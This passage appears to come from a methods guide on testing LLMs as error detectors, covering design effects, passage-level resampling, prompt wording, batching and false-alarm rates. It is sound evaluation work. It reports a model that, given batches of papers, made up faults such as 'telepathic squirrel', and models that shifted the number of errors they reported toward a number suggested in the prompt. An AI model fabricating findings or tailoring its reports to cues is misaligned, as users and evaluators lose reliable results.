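Four hundred one-error versions of 100 passages contain less information than 400 separate passages, because a passage on an obscure subject may be hard in all four versions. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the *design effect*. As *GYROval* (2026) explains, it is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With four versions and a correlation of 0.375, as in the earlier example with easy and hard passages, the design effect is 2.1. The interval widens to ± 6.3 points, about the same as for 188 separate passages.

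Real corrections can be larger. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each text, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Running the same items repeatedly creates the same problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran models five times on 99 coding problems. Treating the 495 results as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

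A simple solution is to resample whole passages, just as Zubeldia and colleagues and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) resample whole papers. The tester draws 100 passages at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all eight versions of each one drawn. The tester does this a few thousand times, recalculates the scores each time, and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same draws give an interval for the gap between observed and predicted recall. Using fewer than about 50 passages would be risky because common methods for grouped data then tend to understate the uncertainty.

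Grouping also makes comparisons between error counts more precise. A hard passage lowers recall at every count, so much of its effect cancels out when the tester compares counts within passages. If results at two counts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for their difference is about 30% narrower than with unrelated passages.

Even so, a test with 100 passages can detect only fairly large effects. With 400 one-error and 200 two-error versions, the gap between observed and predicted recall would have an uncertainty of 6 or 7 points if all the results were independent. The test could probably detect the 9-point shortfall in the table, but not one of 3 points.

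### How the request changes the result

The request to the detector must be the same for every version and must not mention how many errors to expect, because a suggested number can change how many the detector reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, the July 2026 study behind the earlier examples of this, tested six models on 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. Changing the number stated in the request from two below the true count to two above it raised the average number reported by 3.3 to 3.7 for the four GPT and Claude models, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 for the two Gemini models, which reported too few errors under every request.

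Telling the models the correct number of errors made them look better than they were. On 83 of the passages, it raised the average score for reporting the right number by 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the average score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. Saying that a passage contained errors, without giving a number, changed the average count by less than one for every model. Every passage had at least three errors, all of them grammatical, so the study can't show how these requests affect false alarms on clean passages or the detection of a single factual error.

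Other changes in wording also affect how often models flag errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a request that emphasized verification raised two models' detection of planted errors in manuscripts from 12% to 22%. When Zhang and Beheshti told 15 models to prefer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous, seven went from flagging at least 60% of notes to under 40% on at least one set of medical notes. Adding passages doesn't reduce this kind of variation, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out. To measure it, a tester has to repeat the test with another request.

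Asking about many documents at once may cause a different failure. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues planted a typing error, a reversed meaning and an absurd phrase in each of 150 academic papers for *When Auditors Fabricate* (September 2026). They then gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to some of the papers and asked it to find the faults. The table covers the 12 papers Gemini checked alone or in batches of three or seven.

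| Planted fault | Found |
|---|---|
| Absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain" | 9 of 12 |
| Reversed meaning, such as "fragile" for "robust" | 6 of 12 |
| Typing error | 6 of 12 |

With only 36 faults, these results are weak evidence that absurd phrases are easier to find. If absurd phrases and reversed meanings were equally easy to find, a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time. Eight of the 12 absurd phrases were also the same phrase, "dolphin choir", so they were not independent.

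In six batches of eight papers, the model found only 4 of 144 faults and made up others, such as "telepathic squirrel". Batch size alone seems unlikely to explain this, because the model had found 15 of 21 faults in a batch of seven. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have failed to open the linked papers. A tester can avoid both batches and links by putting the text of one passage directly into each request.

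### Reporting misses and false alarms together

MedPhysBench shows why recall should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Nusrat gave most models 150 correct worksheets and 150 with one planted error, and asked them to judge whether each was correct and identify the first wrong step in any that wasn't. These are some of the results.

| Model | Faulty worksheets flagged | Flagged with the right step named | Correct worksheets flagged | Youden's J |
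|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 89% | 3% | 0.87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 77% | 5% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 73% | 42% | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 65% | 67% | 0.29 |

Mistral Large 3 flagged more of the faulty worksheets than GPT-6 Luna did, but it also flagged two-thirds of the correct ones. Youden's J is recall minus the false-alarm rate, so a detector that flags at random scores 0. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so it contains the same information. A benchmark with no correct items can't measure false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which uses 100 planted errors, lists the lack of a false-alarm measure among its limitations.

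Nusrat also tested a rule that does no calculation and flags any final result outside the usual range. It caught 37% of the errors and flagged 5% of the correct results. Much of a model's recall on this benchmark may therefore come from errors large enough to look odd.

GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct worksheets, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. If 1% of worksheets in real use contained an error, as few as 28% of its alarms might be correct. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by including many more clean passages than faulty ones, since clean passages need no inserted errors.

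### What to report

- The number of original passages, the number of versions at each error count, and how people verified the clean ones
- Recall at each error count, with and without localization, and the false-alarm rate on clean passages
- The observed recall at two and four errors beside both predictions
- Intervals calculated by resampling whole passages
- Recall by subtlety, the measure of subtlety, and the models that wrote and filtered the errors
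- The exact request, the model version, the cut-off, the combining rule and the evidence available to the detector
- The number of responses without a usable verdict, and how the scoring treats them
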